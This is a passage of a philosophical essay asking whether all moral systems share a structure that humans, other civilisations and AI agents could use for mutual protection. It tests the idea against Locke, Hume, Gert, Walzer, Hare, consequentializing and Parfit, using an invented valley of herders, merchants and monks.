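# Shared moral structure as a basis for universal cooperation

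## The proposal and the steps of its argument

The proposal is that all moral systems, despite their differences, share an underlying structure, and that agents of every kind, human or not, could use it as the basis for an agreement to protect one another. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether moral systems have anything in common. No single text sets out the whole argument for the proposal. Different writers defend different parts of it, and the parts need to be put together before anyone can judge them.

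Suppose three invented groups live around the same valley. A herding clan puts kinship above everything. A clansman may not kill a cousin or steal his cattle, and he must avenge any cousin an outsider kills. Young men earn respect by raiding other people's herds. In the town, a merchants' guild forbids its members to kill or rob one another and fines those who break a contract. Its rules don't cover outsiders, and guildsmen charge strangers whatever they can get. A monastic order on the hill owns everything in common, so for a monk theft means keeping something back from the store. The monks may not strike or kill one another, and they must feed any traveller who knocks. They also hold that eating meat is a sin, which makes no sense to the herders.

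All three codes forbid killing and robbing the group's own members, and they agree on little else. Could those shared rules support a pact against killing or robbing members of the other groups? Would such a pact protect everyone, including the tinker who passes through twice a year and belongs to none of the groups?

A norm is a standard for how to act or how to judge what others do, and a moral system is a set of norms that a group or an agent holds. An agent is anything that pursues goals and can adjust its conduct to that of others, which includes a herdsman, the guild as a whole, a civilisation and possibly a machine. The scope of a moral system is the set of beings it protects. The clan's system protects only the clan, while the monks' system protects anyone who comes to the gate. Co-protection is an arrangement in which each agent refrains from harming the others and helps guard them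 against harm. It goes beyond a truce, in which groups only leave one another alone, because the guild's watchmen would also turn out when bandits attacked the clan. Universal co-protection covers all agents, including the tinker, other strangers, the weak and non-humans.

This definition of a moral system leaves out what moral systems are for. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, by contrast, defines them as sets of values, norms, institutions and evolved mechanisms that together restrain self-interest and make cooperative societies possible. By his account, a code that did nothing for cooperation would not count as a moral system, so "all moral systems support cooperation" would be true by definition, and we could not learn from it whether the people in the next valley are safe to visit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, definitions of this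 kind also have trouble with moralities that work badly, although a defender can reply that a thing can have a function and perform it badly, as a diseased heart does.

### Two senses of "morality"

The word "morality" has a descriptive sense and a normative one, and it is easy to switch between them mid-argument. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code that a society, group or individual actually holds. An anthropologist can describe a clan's rules about cattle as a morality without approving of them. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions, whether or not anybody lives by it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with food. The things people regard as food, some of them indigestible, have little in common, but what people would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed might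 still form a unified category.

Descriptive moralities have little in common. The same entry identifies one item of content found in everything that any society regards as a morality, a concern with limiting harm to *some* human beings. Beyond that, there may be no shared content and no shared justification, since some groups appeal to religion and others to tradition or human nature. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues looked for shared content in the records of 60 societies. The limit to "some" people is a problem because a code that ranks loyalty above preventing harm may treat a loyal act as blameless even when it badly hurts innocent people outside the group.

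An accurate description of a group's morality does not commit anyone outside the group to follow it, as the archived Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Morality* brings out. A guildsman can know every rule of a herding clan and still sell its members lame horses. Someone who accepts a code as morality in the normative sense, by contrast, accepts that some of his own conduct may be immoral. Evidence about the codes of actual societies therefore cannot show, without a further step, that anyone has a reason to do anything.

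### The five premises

The argument has five premises, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. All moral systems share a structure. *False if some moral systems have nothing in common with the others beyond the name.*
2. That structure includes protection from harm. *False if the codes share only a form, such as having rules and penalties, that a group could fill with any content.*
3. Groups can extend the protection from their members to all agents. *False if protection inside a group depends on something that outsiders cannot share.*
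4. Agents unlike humans would have the structure or recognise it. *False if it rests on the peculiarities of human biology and history.*
5. Agents that recognise the structure have reason to act on it. *False if an agent could understand it perfectly and have nothing to gain by respecting it.*

Conclusion: universal co-protection is attainable.

The five premises support the claim that universal co-protection is "attainable", not that it will come about, since a stronger reason against acting can outweigh a reason to act. The conclusion also does not amount to a duty.

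The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts the first premise, at least for moral judgments. He argues that harm to others cannot unite them, because many people morally condemn acts they know to be harmless, such as burning a flag. He finds no distinctive brain pattern that they share. He also rejects a shared social function as what unites them, because many nonmoral judgments also help societies run. If he is right, morality has no essence for the first premise to describe. The proposal might still survive in a weaker form, because a pact needs some item that every code contains, and that item need not be what makes the codes moral. For example, the monks' ban on meat can be as moral a rule as any other and still not belong in an agreement with herders.

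### Locke and Hume on moral agreement

The dispute over whether people agree in morals is much older than the proposal. In the chapter *No Innate Practical Principles* of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke argued that nobody is born with moral principles already in mind, and his main evidence was disagreement. He thought almost every moral principle was slighted and condemned by whole societies somewhere. He cited travellers' tales, which he readily believed, of peoples who buried children alive or left their sick to die in the open, and added that the Greeks and Romans had exposed unwanted infants without remorse. He made an exception for the rules "absolutely necessary to hold society together", but remarked that people commonly neglect even these in dealings between one society and another. He gave the example of robbers who keep faith with each other because their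 gang would otherwise fall apart, but who plunder or kill the next honest man they meet. Locke thus comes close to granting that every lasting group protects its members, but his example shows that an outsider can infer little from this about how the group will treat him.

The case for agreement comes from Hume's *A Dialogue*. A traveller called Palamedes describes a country whose most admired citizen put his own child to death, helped to stab a friend who had once saved his life, and finally hanged himself, which his countrymen applauded. The country is a disguised ancient Athens, though the stabbing is based on the murder of Caesar. Palamedes concludes that fashion, custom and law are the chief foundation of moral judgment. The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, yet both spring from the same mountain and flow by the same gravity, and only the slope of the ground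 sends them different ways. He thinks people everywhere likewise reason from the same moral principles but reach different conclusions. Even customs he finds absurd have defenders who appeal to friendship, sympathy and fidelity, qualities "esteemed in all nations and ages".

Locke took the exposure of infants as proof that "parents, preserve your children" is not a universal rule. Hume, discussing the same practice, has the Athenian father explain that he acts out of love, because he thinks the poverty the child would inherit is a greater evil than a death it cannot dread or feel. That may well be a fair account of the father, but the infant still dies. People can share a principle and differ completely over what it allows them to do to the same helpless being, so evidence that they share one is not yet evidence that they will protect the same beings. Hume trusted sounder reasoning and wider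 experience to correct mistaken conclusions. The proposal would need that correction to happen reliably, and early enough to prevent the harm.

Hume was also clearer than most about how far protection reaches. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argues that justice exists because it is useful. In his account, a family adopts the rules it needs to live together but does not apply them to the rest of mankind. When several families form a society, the rules apply to all its members but to no one outside it. When societies begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage, the boundaries of justice widen again.

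That helps the clan and the guild, which have cattle and cloth to exchange, but it is worse for the weak. In the same discussion Hume imagines creatures that live among us and can reason, but are so feeble in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He says humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would hold their possessions only by our permission. If usefulness is the only thing that extends protection to outsiders, the third premise holds for those who are useful or dangerous and fails for the rest. Hume's "humanity" might extend protection further, since he thinks it lets us disapprove of cruelty in any country or age, but he also concedes that it may be too weak to make us move a finger.

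The fourth premise depends on the answer to a question Hume raises at the start of the *Enquiry*: whether moral distinctions are the same for every rational being, as truths are, or rest on how humans in particular are made, as the perception of beauty does. He suspected that reason and feeling both play a part, and that the final verdict probably comes from an inner sense that nature has made universal in humans. Such a sense would strongly support a pact among humans, but it gives no grounds for expecting the same sense in a mind with a different origin.

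### Why the argument does not depend on moral realism

The argument does not require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. The first four premises concern what moral codes contain, how far groups can stretch them, and what other agents would hold or recognise. Someone who believed in no moral facts could investigate all of this. The fifth premise concerns reasons, but these can be everyday reasons, because an agent that wants anything will usually get more of it if others leave it in peace.

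The conclusion does not imply moral realism either. Seafaring peoples who had never met might all build boats with pointed bows, because blunt ones meet more resistance in water everywhere. Their agreement would not show that boats ought to have pointed bows regardless of whether anyone wants to sail. Agents could converge on rules against killing for equally practical reasons. Moral truths might also exist without bringing agents any closer to agreement. Locke, for example, thought moral rules were as certain as the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and blamed people for failing to work them out.

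### Temptation and coordination

Whether agents have reason to act on a shared structure depends partly on their situation, as two simple games illustrate. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

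In the valley version of the game, the clan and the guild replace the prisoners. Each sends goods over the same mountain pass, once only, and must choose whether to hold back or raid the other. The outcomes below use the payoffs in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, with the clan's listed first.

| | Guild holds back | Guild raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Clan holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
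| **Clan raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the guild holds back, the clan gets 5 by raiding and 3 by holding back. If the guild raids, the clan gets 1 by raiding and 0 by holding back. The clan therefore does better by raiding whatever the guild does, and knowing the guild's move in advance would not change that. The same reasoning applies to the guild, so both raid and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. A shared moral code does not help by itself. Even if both groups know that they both condemn robbery, each still does better by raiding unless that knowledge changes what they stand to gain or lose.

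Repetition can change this. If the two groups use the pass every season, a raid this year may bring retaliation next year. Steady restraint is worth 3 a season to each group, compared with 1 for constant raiding and an average of 2.5 for taking turns robbing each other. Restraint therefore becomes worthwhile in the long run, but a group that expects never to return is as tempted to raid as before.

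Other situations contain no temptation. The AI researcher Andrew Critch borrows a familiar example in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), an essay on moral answers that strangers could coordinate on. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but they haven't named a place or time, and the phone network is down. Most people pick the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each goes there because each expects the other to expect it, whether or not they like the tower. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an answer that people choose when they must match one another without communicating.

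Rules against killing and robbing could be a Schelling point for the valley. If the three groups had to guess which terms the others would accept, each would do well to guess the prohibitions that all of them already enforce at home, and nobody would guess the ban on meat. But people who meet at the Eiffel Tower have no motive to sneak off afterwards, whereas the clan, having agreed not to rob the guild, would still gain from robbing it once and getting away with it. A common structure can help agents settle the terms of a pact, but the terms will hold only if breaking them leaves a member worse off or if the members would not want to break them.

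### Why the question has returned

Locke and Hume argued about human beings, who all have the same kind of body, go through childhood and need one another. People now ask the same question about parties that may share none of these traits. Critch considers humans, AI systems and any other civilisations that may exist. His practical examples are software agents that must agree on common rules while keeping their users' data private, and space expeditions too far apart to wait for each other's signals. Such parties cannot rely on shared customs and sometimes cannot negotiate at all, so a norm that each could work out alone would be very useful to them.

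The forum text *Morality as Cooperation Part II* contains a version of the fifth premise that requires even less agreement, since agents don't have to share ultimate ends. Agents with different objectives and moral codes can still gain from cooperating over time, because money, power and computing resources are useful for almost any objective. The most obvious gain is protection from harm, which lets each agent pursue its own objectives.

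However, the reasoning relies on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it applies to agents that expect to meet again and can help or harm one another. An agent strong enough to take what it wants without fear of reprisal is in the same position as Hume's humans among the feeble creatures, and it would need some other reason to hold back.

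## What it can mean for moral systems to share a structure

The first premise is that all moral systems share a structure. Whether this is true depends on what "structure" means, and writers on the subject have used the word in at least four different senses.

Moral systems share rules if they all forbid or require the same acts, as the clan, the guild and the monks all forbid killing a fellow member. They share a logical form if every judgment people make within them obeys the same constraint or fits the same pattern, whatever act it concerns. One such constraint would be a requirement to judge two people alike when they are in the same position. Moral systems share a function if each serves the same purpose for the people who hold it and survives because it does so, even if one group relies on fines and another on vows. They share a procedure if a single method of choosing rules, such as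 asking which rules everyone concerned could accept, would produce the rules of each.

Moral systems can be alike in one of these ways and differ in the others, just as two locks can do the same job without sharing a part. The proposal therefore works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "shared structure". The structure that satisfies the first premise must also include protection from harm, which is the second premise.

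### Gert's common morality

The American philosopher Bernard Gert made the most detailed case for shared rules. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, he describes common morality as the system thoughtful people already use, usually without being able to state it, much as they speak a language without knowing how to list its rules.

He calls it a public system, meaning that everyone to whom it applies knows what it forbids, requires, discourages, encourages and allows, and that it is not irrational for any of them to accept it as a way to guide and judge their own conduct. Football is a public system too, but it applies only to people who are playing. Morality applies to all rational persons who are responsible for their actions. Unlike football, it has no referee, so some moral disputes are never settled.

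The goal of the system is to lessen harm to those it protects. Gert counts five harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. People rank them differently, but every rational person avoids all five unless they have an adequate reason not to. Five of his ten rules each forbid directly causing one of these harms. The other five prohibit deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting the duties of one's job or role. A single lie may hurt nobody, but harm always follows when people in general stop obeying the rule against deceiving.

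Each of the ten rules is a pro tanto norm, one that counts against an act without settling whether to do it. To justify breaking a rule, a person first describes the violation by its morally relevant features, such as which harms it would cause or prevent and whether there is an emergency. He then compares what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew it was not. It is easy to justify breaking a trivial promise in order to help an injured person. The test applies to everyone equally, so a man who approves when his friend wrongs a stranger must also approve when a stranger does the same to his friend.

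As evidence that people agree on all this, Gert cites how little they hesitate. Nobody has to think hard, for example, before condemning a man who hurts others simply because he dislikes them. He thinks philosophers overlook this agreement because they write about abortion and the treatment of animals, which make up a small part of moral life, and then assume that if people can disagree about some moral questions, they can disagree about all of them. Even hard disputes have common ground. People who argue over whether the speed limit should be 100 or 130 kilometres an hour are weighing a small loss of freedom for millions against some deaths and injuries, and both sides regard both as harms.

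These rules supply only part of co-protection, because they require people to refrain from harming others but not to help guard them against harm. A person can obey "do not kill" towards everyone at once, but nobody can relieve everyone's pain. Gert therefore treats preventing harm as a moral ideal, which morality encourages but doesn't require, and which people may pursue on behalf of any group they like. Under common morality, the guild may not rob the clan, but its watchmen don't have to step in when bandits do. The ten rules don't include a pact to help, but they could make one binding. If the guild promised to help, the rule about promises would apply to it, and the rule about duties would apply to any watchman who took the job.

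The main objection concerns whom morality protects. Gert admits that people disagree about whether it protects embryos and animals, but he says everyone agrees that it impartially protects all moral agents, that is, everyone whose actions are open to moral judgment. This is hard to believe as a description of actual societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a morality in the descriptive sense might allow slavery and might not be impartial towards all moral agents. The herders in the valley know that guildsmen are moral agents, since they blame guildsmen for selling lame horses, but they still admire the young man who drives off a guildsman's cattle.

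Gert can answer that he is describing a justified system, one that all impartial rational people would accept, and that the herders' code falls short of it. He then keeps the full protection but gives up the claim that every code provides it. Common morality becomes a standard for judging the valley's codes, and the herders could deny that it applies to them.

Gert's account presupposes that people are vulnerable and fallible, so an agent that nobody could kill, hurt or confine would have much less reason to accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gert also thought that acting morally is always rationally permissible but not always rationally required, so an agent could agree with him about all ten rules and break one without being irrational.

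### The Golden Rule in the Global Ethic

Other writers have looked for one common rule instead of ten. The best-known attempt is the Parliament of the World's Religions' *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* (1993), which the theologian Hans Küng drafted for a gathering in Chicago. According to the Global Ethic Foundation's *Global Ethic Standards*, the delegates debated the draft intensely before adopting it, and the Dalai Lama signed it. The Berkley Center's *The Global Ethic* explains that Küng wanted believers to recognise their own moral codes in the declaration but avoided explicitly religious language so as not to exclude anyone.

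The declaration gives the Golden Rule in its negative form, not doing to others what you don't want done to yourself, and in its positive form, doing to others what you want done to yourself. It presents the rule as unconditional for families, races, nations and religions. The four directives that follow call for non-violence, a just economic order, truthfulness, and partnership between men and women.

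This is weaker evidence of a universal rule than it might seem. The text attributes the Golden Rule to "many" traditions and the directives to "most" religions, not all. The signatories were attending an interfaith meeting, so they presumably wanted agreement more than the average believer does. People can also endorse a rule without following it, and the declaration acknowledges that religious leaders repeatedly incite hatred and bless wars.

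The rule itself also has a problem, because what it requires depends on what a person happens to want, and it leaves open who the "others" are. Gert considers it often misleading. Taken literally, it would require a judge who would hate to go to prison to release a burglar, and it would let a man who enjoys duels challenge anyone he meets.

The declaration settles whom its rules protect by adding a second principle, that every human being must be treated humanely regardless of race, language, ability or origin. It also rejects collective selfishness, including nationalism. These additions would protect the tinker, but the clan's code lacks them, so nobody could have found them by looking for what all codes have in common.

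### Walzer's thin morality

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer makes a weaker claim. In a lecture from the 1980s (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024), he says he believes virtually every human society has accepted prohibitions of murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. He calls them almost universal to protect himself "against the odd anthropological example". He says they provide "only a framework" because a society would have to fill in the details before anyone could live by them.

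Those details include what words like "murder" and "betrayal" mean. Walzer points out that we have no definition of them that comes before the meanings particular societies give them. Suppose a clansman kills the guildsman who killed his cousin. The guild calls this murder, and the clan calls it a duty. Both groups forbid murder, but they disagree about whether the clansman committed it.

In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer (1994) calls the full morality of a particular society "thick", because it is bound up with that society's history and shared meanings. A "thin" morality consists of what people in different societies have in common. Walzer argues that morality is thick from the beginning and that people speak in thin terms only on special occasions. Every thick morality contains the makings of a thin one, but he denies that societies began with a thin morality and built their own on top, as the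 lecture's description of full moral cultures as elaborations of the minimal code could suggest.

His example of such an occasion is a march in Prague in 1989, where people carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Television viewers in other countries understood the signs at once, because they too objected to lying officials and arbitrary arrests. The same viewers might have disagreed with the marchers about how a country should distribute medical care. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* quotes him as saying that the moral minimum picks out "some reiterated features" of thick moralities.

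Cooking is a rough comparison. Many cuisines include some kind of flatbread, and a traveller can usually count on finding it, but cooks did not derive their other dishes from it.

Whether the shared part of a moral code is its foundation or only one item among many matters when that part conflicts with the rest. If a ban on killing were the foundation of the clan's morality, someone could tell an avenger that he was undermining the basis of his own beliefs. That argument fails if the ban is only one item, because vengeance may be just as fundamental to his code. The proposal therefore can't assume that the shared part will take priority.

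A pact doesn't need a common foundation, however, as another story in Walzer's lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values suggests. Travellers from different moral cultures meet somewhere neutral, such as outer space, and have to cooperate for a time. They may well find principles that suit them all, but Walzer sees no reason why they should live by these when they go home. Expecting this would be like taking a hotel room as the model for a house. He grants that exiles, refugees and stateless people do need the protection of a hotel room.

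The tinker is in their position. Under universal co-protection, the herders and the guild must provide something like a hotel but need not change their homes, so a thin morality is enough as long as its rules cover strangers. Walzer thinks moral rules have been extended this way before. He argues that moral progress comes less from new principles than from including people whom the old principles had left out.

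### Hare and the fanatic

The English philosopher R. M. Hare looked for the common element in the logic of moral judgments rather than their content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in his early books that a moral judgment is one that a person would universalize and that overrides their nonmoral judgments. Universalizability means that anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must make the same judgment about every situation with the same general features, no matter who is in which position. General features can't include proper names, so a man can't claim a right to be paid first just because he is who he is.

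Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "ought". In his view, someone who says that one person ought to do something but denies it of another in exactly the same position has misused the word, just as someone would misuse "red" by applying it to one thing but not to another of exactly the same colour. He also thought that moral judgments are prescriptive, meaning that a person who sincerely accepts that something ought to happen is committed to wanting it to happen.

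An example adapted from his *Freedom and Reason* (1963) combines the two. Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. Ben is inclined to say that he ought to have Ann locked up, but then he has to accept that Carl ought to have him locked up, since Carl is his creditor just as he is Ann's. He doesn't want that, so he can't honestly make the judgment. The argument uses only logic, the facts, Ben's own wishes and his ability to imagine being in Ann's place, without assuming that cruelty is wrong. It also deals with the case of the judge and the burglar, because the judge has to imagine being each of the burglar's victims as well as the burglar.

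The argument works because Ben doesn't want to go to prison, and Hare recognized that it would fail if Ben didn't mind. He used the word "fanatic" for someone who cares more about an ideal than about anybody's interests, including his own. Suppose a Nazi believes that Jews should die because they are Jews, then sees convincing proof that he and his wife were born to Jewish parents. Most people in his place would find a reason to drop the principle, but a true fanatic would agree to go to the camp with his family. He would be making no logical mistake, because he applies his rule to everyone, including himself.

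Hare first replied that such fanatics are rare, and that ordinary Nazis had failed to imagine what their victims' lives were like. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he went further, arguing that anyone who fully grasps what a victim suffers will wish, as strongly as the victim does, not to suffer it in the victim's place. The fanatic could then keep his principle only if his attachment to it outweighed the combined wishes of everyone it would kill.

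It isn't clear why understanding another person's wish should make someone share it. A torturer may understand how badly his prisoner wants him to stop. Even if Hare is right, the victims' protection depends on a fact about human imagination, because the form of moral judgment alone would not rule out what the fanatic wants to do.

Not every moral code clearly has this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a descriptive morality may not be universalizable in any significant way. The monks, for example, think they must own everything in common but don't think the herders must. Hare's defenders can make the rule universal by restating it to apply to anyone who has taken a monk's vows. But then the rule that anyone may rob people outside his own group also counts as universal. A herder can accept that rule without being a fanatic if he regards losing cattle to a cleverer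 raider as part of life.

### Turning any theory into a ranking

Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, offers another candidate for a universal form. Rules against lying or breaking promises seem to contradict it because they forbid an act even when it would make things better overall. To "consequentialize" such a rule is to devise a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. For an absolute ban on lying, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests that each agent should regard her own lies as infinitely bad. The philosopher James Dreier has defended the claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act.

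Suppose a moral rule forbids everyone to break promises. Aldo, a guildsman, has promised to deliver wool to a weaver today, and he has only one cart. In the first case, two colleagues will break promises of their own unless he lends them the cart instead. In the second, nobody else needs the cart, but the trip will lame his horse, and he will then break two promises next week. Under this rule, he must deliver the wool in both cases. The table shows how many promises get broken.

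| | By anyone | By Aldo | By Aldo today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First case: he delivers** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **First case: he doesn't** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Second case: he delivers** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Second case: he doesn't** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One possible ranking treats fewer broken promises as better, no matter who breaks them. By this ranking, Aldo should keep the wool at home in both cases, which contradicts the rule. A second ranking is relative to the agent, so Aldo counts only his own broken promises. It gives the right answer in the first case, where following the rule leaves him with no broken promises instead of one. It gives the wrong answer in the second, because breaking one promise today saves him from breaking two next week.

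The last step is to make the ranking relative to time as well. Let *n* be the number of promises that a given agent breaks at a given time. For that agent at that time, one outcome ranks above another exactly when its *n* is smaller, and an act is right when no available alternative leads to a higher-ranked outcome. For Aldo today, *n* is 0 if he delivers the wool and 1 if he stays at home in both cases, so he should deliver. Next week his new ranking will count the promises due then, and his colleagues have their own rankings. The rewritten theory now gives the same verdicts as the rule.

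Aldo behaves exactly as he did before, which is a problem for treating the ranking as a shared structure. If every possible code can be expressed as a ranking, then having a ranking doesn't rule out any code. A ranking can reproduce a rule in favour of breaking promises as easily as a rule against breaking them, and a gang that values outcomes by the number of strangers it has robbed is also maximising a ranking.

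Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, agrees that consequentialism would be empty if every moral theory could be restated in consequentialist form, but he argues that some can't. He breaks consequentialism down into three conditions and, for each condition, describes theories that violate it.

Agent neutrality requires the same ranking for everyone. Aldo's ranking differs from his colleagues', so the rewritten rule isn't consequentialist on Brown's definition. The second condition rules out moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. If Aldo has promised the cart to two people for the same morning, then under a strict code he may do wrong whichever person he disappoints. A ranking can only rank the two outcomes equally, which makes either choice permissible.

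Brown's third condition, dominance, in effect requires a theory's verdicts about different sets of options to fit a single ranking. Some rules of courtesy fail this condition. A guest who must never take the largest helping has to choose the small plate when the only other plate is medium. If a large plate is added, the medium one becomes acceptable. No fixed ranking of the small and medium plates gives both answers. A consequentializer could say that taking the medium plate is a different outcome when it is the largest on the table, but then the description of the outcomes explains the verdicts, which the ranking was supposed to do.

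*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes the first of these limits. It argues against Brown that a consequentialism with one ranking for everybody can still include constraints on an agent's own acts, provided that agents assess states of affairs in first-person terms. But the proposal gains little whoever is right, because Brown's conditions restrict the pattern of a theory's verdicts and don't restrict who gets hurt. For example, a code could require everyone, victims included, to make one particular gang as rich as possible. This code would meet all three conditions, since it has a single ranking for all agents, always permits at least one act, and gives consistent verdicts, but it would protect nobody.

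### The same function and the same procedure

Moral systems share a function when they do the same job. The most developed account of such a function is Curry and colleagues' theory that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. A code's benefit to the group that holds it counts as its function only if that benefit helps explain why the code exists or has lasted. Knowing that a rule promotes cooperation does not settle who benefits, since the rule can help members of a group cooperate to rob their neighbours.

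A shared procedure is a method for choosing rules. Derek Parfit and Ken Binmore, whose theories are very different, both connect morality with what people would agree to under suitable conditions. An exact version of the procedure has to specify who takes part, what they know and what happens if they fail to agree. Who takes part has the most influence on who ends up protected. Herders meeting alone would probably keep the custom of raiding the guild, but the meeting would probably abolish it if the guild also took part and had a veto.

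### The code of a raiding band

Suppose a band of raiders divide their loot equally, never lie to one another, and would rather die than abandon a wounded comrade, but they rob, enslave or kill anyone else they can catch. Locke's robbers kept faith with one another only to hold their gang together. The raiders' code is a moral system because they also believe in it, and they despise a man who spares a stranger when killing the stranger would have made his comrades safer.

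If sharing rules means having some ban on killing and deceiving that covers some people, the raiders' code shares them. But the ban covers only the raiders, so it doesn't protect their captives. If sharing rules means having Gert's rules with Gert's scope, the raiders' code doesn't qualify. Gert would say that the raiders' loyalty doesn't even give them a duty to help on a raid, just as a getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape. That may be a sound criticism of the raiders, but it isn't evidence that they have the same rules as everyone else.

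The raiders' code easily passes Hare's test. Their chief holds that any band may plunder those who don't belong to it, and he accepts that this applies to him too. If another band raids his camp, he will fight as hard as he can, but he won't complain that they have wronged him. His code is even easier to rewrite as a ranking of outcomes. He ranks outcomes in which he doesn't betray a comrade above those in which he does, and among the former he prefers the ones with more loot.

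The code also serves its function well. Raiders who trust one another can attack larger settlements than raiders who don't, so cooperation within the band makes it more dangerous to outsiders.

The result of a shared procedure depends on who takes part. A vote among the raiders would confirm their code, but the code would fail if their victims also had to agree. The band has never asked its victims and sees no reason to, so it doesn't already share with anyone the procedure that would protect them.

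So the senses of "structure" that most easily fit the raiders' code do nothing for their victims, and the senses that would protect the victims exclude it. An argument for universal co-protection may therefore use one sense to support its first premise and another to support its second. The safest way to make both premises true is to rely on the rules that nearly every society applies to its own members. These rules do protect people from harm, but only members, so the third premise has to supply everything outsiders would need.

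| What moral systems might share | How widely it holds | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that cover members | Nearly every known society | Members |
| Rules that cover all moral agents | Excludes the clan and the raiders | All moral agents |
| Form: universalizability | Most codes, if worded generously | Nobody in particular |
| Form: a ranking of outcomes | Almost any code | Nobody in particular |
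| Function: cooperation | Probably most codes that last | Those whose cooperation the group needs |
| Procedure: agreement by all concerned | Few codes as people live by them | Everyone whose agreement counts |

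## Whether rival ethical theories reach the same principles

A clan, a guild and a monastery that never chose their rules together could still share a procedure beneath their disagreements. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that philosophers who start from opposed theories might all reach the same principles once they had repaired the faults in each theory. The game theorist Ken Binmore argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that people everywhere might already decide what is fair in the same way and differ only in the figures they put into the calculation.

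### Parfit's three tests

Parfit called his result the Triple Theory because he thought three tests for wrong acts, which philosophers usually treat as rivals, pick out the same principles.

The Kantian test comes from Immanuel Kant's rule that a person should act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that she could will to be a universal law. McNaughton and Rawling (2014) illustrate it in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* with Kant's example of a lying promise. If everyone made such promises whenever it benefited them, nobody would believe a promise, so a liar can't coherently will that everyone do as he does.

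Parfit thought Kant's test needed revising. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, a lecture that preceded the book, Parfit (2004) imagines a hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away Black guests. Every hotel owner nearby does the same, and he is happy for this to continue, so he can will his policy as a universal law. Under Kant's test, he considers what would happen if everyone did this to others, not what it would be like if others did it to him. A clan too strong to be raided could approve of universal raiding for the same reason. In Parfit's revised version, people ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance *everyone*, including the guests turned away, could rationally will.

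The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed the contractualist test, by which an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A person can reject a principle because of the burden it would place on her. For example, a blind pedestrian could reject a rule that people who dig up the pavement need only put out warning lights. But if the rule required ever sturdier barriers, the digger would eventually have a reasonable objection too.

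Rule consequentialists judge whole codes of rules, not single acts, by their results. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose general acceptance would make things go best, so an act can be right even when another would have done more good. The burden of teaching a code also counts. McNaughton and Rawling object that, in a society devoted to bear-baiting, the best code might permit it because stamping it out would be too great a burden.

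Parfit designed his revised Kantian test to avoid negotiation. In a negotiation, the party that can best do without an agreement can hold out for better terms, and in the valley that party is whoever has the most spears. Parfit instead has each person imagine, separately, that she alone could choose the principles everyone will accept. A principle passes only if every person could rationally choose it. Since people choose separately, nobody can gain better terms by threatening to walk out. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, dealt with bargaining power differently, by imagining people who choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" without knowing who they are. Parfit complains that this suppresses disagreements instead of resolving them. In Parfit's test, the tinker knows that he is the tinker and can object to a principle because of his position.

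Suppose a herder and a guildsman find ten sacks of salt on a mountain pass. Nobody owns the salt, neither man needs it more, and each sack is worth as much to one as to the other. Parfit argues that in cases like this everyone could rationally choose a principle of equal shares, but nobody could rationally choose one that gave him less. The herder might generously let this guildsman have seven sacks, but a principle that gave herders less would apply to every other herder too, and he has no reason to want that. Any unequal division gives someone less than an equal share, so equal division is the only principle both men could rationally choose.

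The test works only if most cases are like this one. If people could rationally choose several conflicting principles, or none, the test would allow or rule out far too much.

### From what everyone could will to what would be best

The salt is an easy case because the total benefit is the same however the men divide it. Parfit's larger argument covers cases where it isn't. He calls principles "optimific" if their universal acceptance would make things go best, meaning best from an impartial point of view, where everyone matters equally. McNaughton and Rawling's outline of the argument comes to this:

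1. People ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. A person can rationally choose whatever she has sufficient reasons to choose.
3. Everyone's strongest impartial reasons favour the optimific principles.
4. No conflicting reasons decisively outweigh those impartial reasons, for anyone.
5. Everyone therefore has sufficient reasons to choose the optimific principles.
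6. There is no other set of principles that everyone has sufficient reasons to choose.

Conclusion: people ought to follow the optimific principles, as rule consequentialists say.

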